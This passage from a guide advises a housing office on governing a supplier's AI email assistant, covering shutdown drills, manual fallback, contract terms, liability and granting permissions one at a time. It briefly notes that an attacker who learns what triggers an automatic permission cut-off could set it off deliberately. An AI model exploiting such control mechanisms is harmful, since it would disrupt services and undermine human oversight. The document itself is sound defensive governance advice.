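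The office should practise the first three steps outside working hours and time them. A drill at two in the morning might reveal that the only employee who can disable accounts is on holiday. The agencies also recommend automatic rules that cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, which would act faster than any employee. But an attacker who learned what triggers such a rule could set it off to disrupt the service, so the rule should remove only the dangerous permissions.

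Switching off can't bring back stolen data or money that has already left the bank.

#### A manual fallback

Managers will hesitate to switch off a system they can't do without. If the office receives 400 emails a week and a caseworker needs six minutes for each, answering them by hand takes 40 hours, or about one full-time job. The office should know who would do that work and what they would stop doing. They would answer emails about refunds due that week first.

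The estimate is optimistic, since an attack would also bring calls from worried tenants. Staff who have relied on the assistant for two years may have forgotten how to search the case files, and new staff may never have learned. Working without the assistant one day each quarter would give staff practice and show whether six minutes is realistic.

### Contract terms

The office can set its own permissions and alarms, but it needs the supplier's agreement for the rest. These terms matter most:

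| Term | What the contract should provide | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Notice within a day of suspecting an attack, including one at a sub-supplier, with a list of credentials to cancel | Notice once the supplier has "confirmed" that the customer is affected |
| Changes | Notice before a change to the model, standing instructions, tools or sub-suppliers, and no new permission without the buyer's consent. Urgent security fixes can come first and the notice afterwards | A web page that the supplier may update at any time |
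| Testing | The buyer or its specialists may attack a test copy that has the same tools, and the supplier obtains any consent needed from its model and hosting companies | A summary of the supplier's own tests |
| Sub-suppliers | The same duties for every company that holds the buyer's data or credentials, or can change the product's software | Duties only for companies that store data |
| Suspension and logs | The buyer may suspend the system without giving a reason, and receives the logs within hours | Suspension only after a proven breach of contract |
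| Liability | A separate, higher limit for losses from attacks, and help with the cost of warning and repaying people | One limit for everything |
| Exit | Deletion of data everywhere, including at sub-suppliers, cancellation of credentials, and help with moving to another product | Deletion "in line with our policies" |

Salesloft's first statement about the Drift breach wrongly reassured some customers, which shows why suppliers should notify customers as soon as they suspect a breach. An early warning might also have been wrong about the details, but it would have let customers cancel their tokens before looking into what had happened.

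Some notice duties apply whatever the contract says. In the EU and the UK, a supplier that handles personal data for a customer must tell the customer about a data breach without undue delay, and the customer usually has 72 hours after learning of a notifiable breach to inform the regulator. These duties cover only breaches of personal data, not failed attacks or flaws that nobody has used yet, although the office would want to know about both. The 72-hour duty in GSA's clause has a similar gap, because an attacker could break into a supplier that had complied with every term.

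The office should compare the contract's liability limit with its possible losses, as well as checking the wording. Many software contracts limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees. If the assistant costs £80,000 a year, that limit would cover one fifteenth of a £1.2 million loss. A small supplier may be unable to pay more, whatever it has signed, so the office should ask what the supplier's insurance covers. GSA's own clause contains a narrow limit. Will reports that when the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor pays for removing the system only up to 25% of the value of the affected order.

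The exit terms will matter even if nothing goes wrong, because suppliers retire products. A forgotten token for an assistant the office stopped using last year is as useful to a thief as a current one, and nobody will be monitoring it. The office should cancel every credential itself on the last day, without waiting for the supplier to confirm.

If a supplier won't negotiate with a single office, the office should ask for the terms that are easiest for the supplier to grant, usually early notice, access to logs and the right to suspend. If the supplier refuses even those, the office can still get some of the protection by tightening permissions in its own systems.

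### Accepting, restricting or refusing

It is better for buyers to decide on each permission separately than to accept or reject the whole product, as they often do, because the permissions carry very different risks. The housing office can let the assistant save drafts, restrict its searches to the file of the tenant whose email it is reading, and deny it any access to the files of the thirty tenants in hiding.

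Accepting a risk means that a named manager has read what could go wrong and judged the remaining harm tolerable for a fixed period. Restricting suits most permissions that are useful but dangerous. The office should refuse the permission, or the product if it won't work without it, in any of these situations:

- A successful attack could cause harm that nobody can undo, and no safeguard outside the model would prevent it.
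- The supplier can't explain what the system can reach or how to stop it.
- The office could not manage without the system for even a few days.

Refusing to approve the assistant has risks too. Caseworkers also fall for forged emails and mistype account numbers, and staff without an approved assistant may paste tenants' letters into a public chatbot. The office should therefore compare the assistant with what would happen without it, rather than with a perfect manual service.

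The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks seems to rule out the bank-account update. The office's safeguards partly address that concern, because the assistant only proposes each change and a caseworker decides after phoning the tenant. But the phone call also removes most of the benefit. If reaching a tenant takes twenty minutes on average, counting failed calls, and typing a new account number takes one, the assistant saves the caseworker only one minute. The office may reasonably conclude that the assistant's permission to update bank accounts is no longer worth keeping.

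The office can test this by introducing the assistant in stages, as the agencies recommend. For the first three months, the assistant could only draft replies, while the office measures the time saved and practises switching it off. The office would then decide on each further permission separately, and each would lapse after a year unless somebody renewed it. An expiry date is safer than a reminder to review because the permission ends if everybody forgets.

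The office should reopen this decision before that date if an event reopens its impact assessment, such as a new model or an attack on another customer, or if a shutdown drill fails or the approval tests give a poor result. The UK code advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and test it again, and the office could ask for those results before it lets the updated assistant keep its permissions. It should also finish one review well before the last day for cancelling the contract. If the contract renews automatically in April and requires three months' notice, a review in March is too late to stop the renewal.
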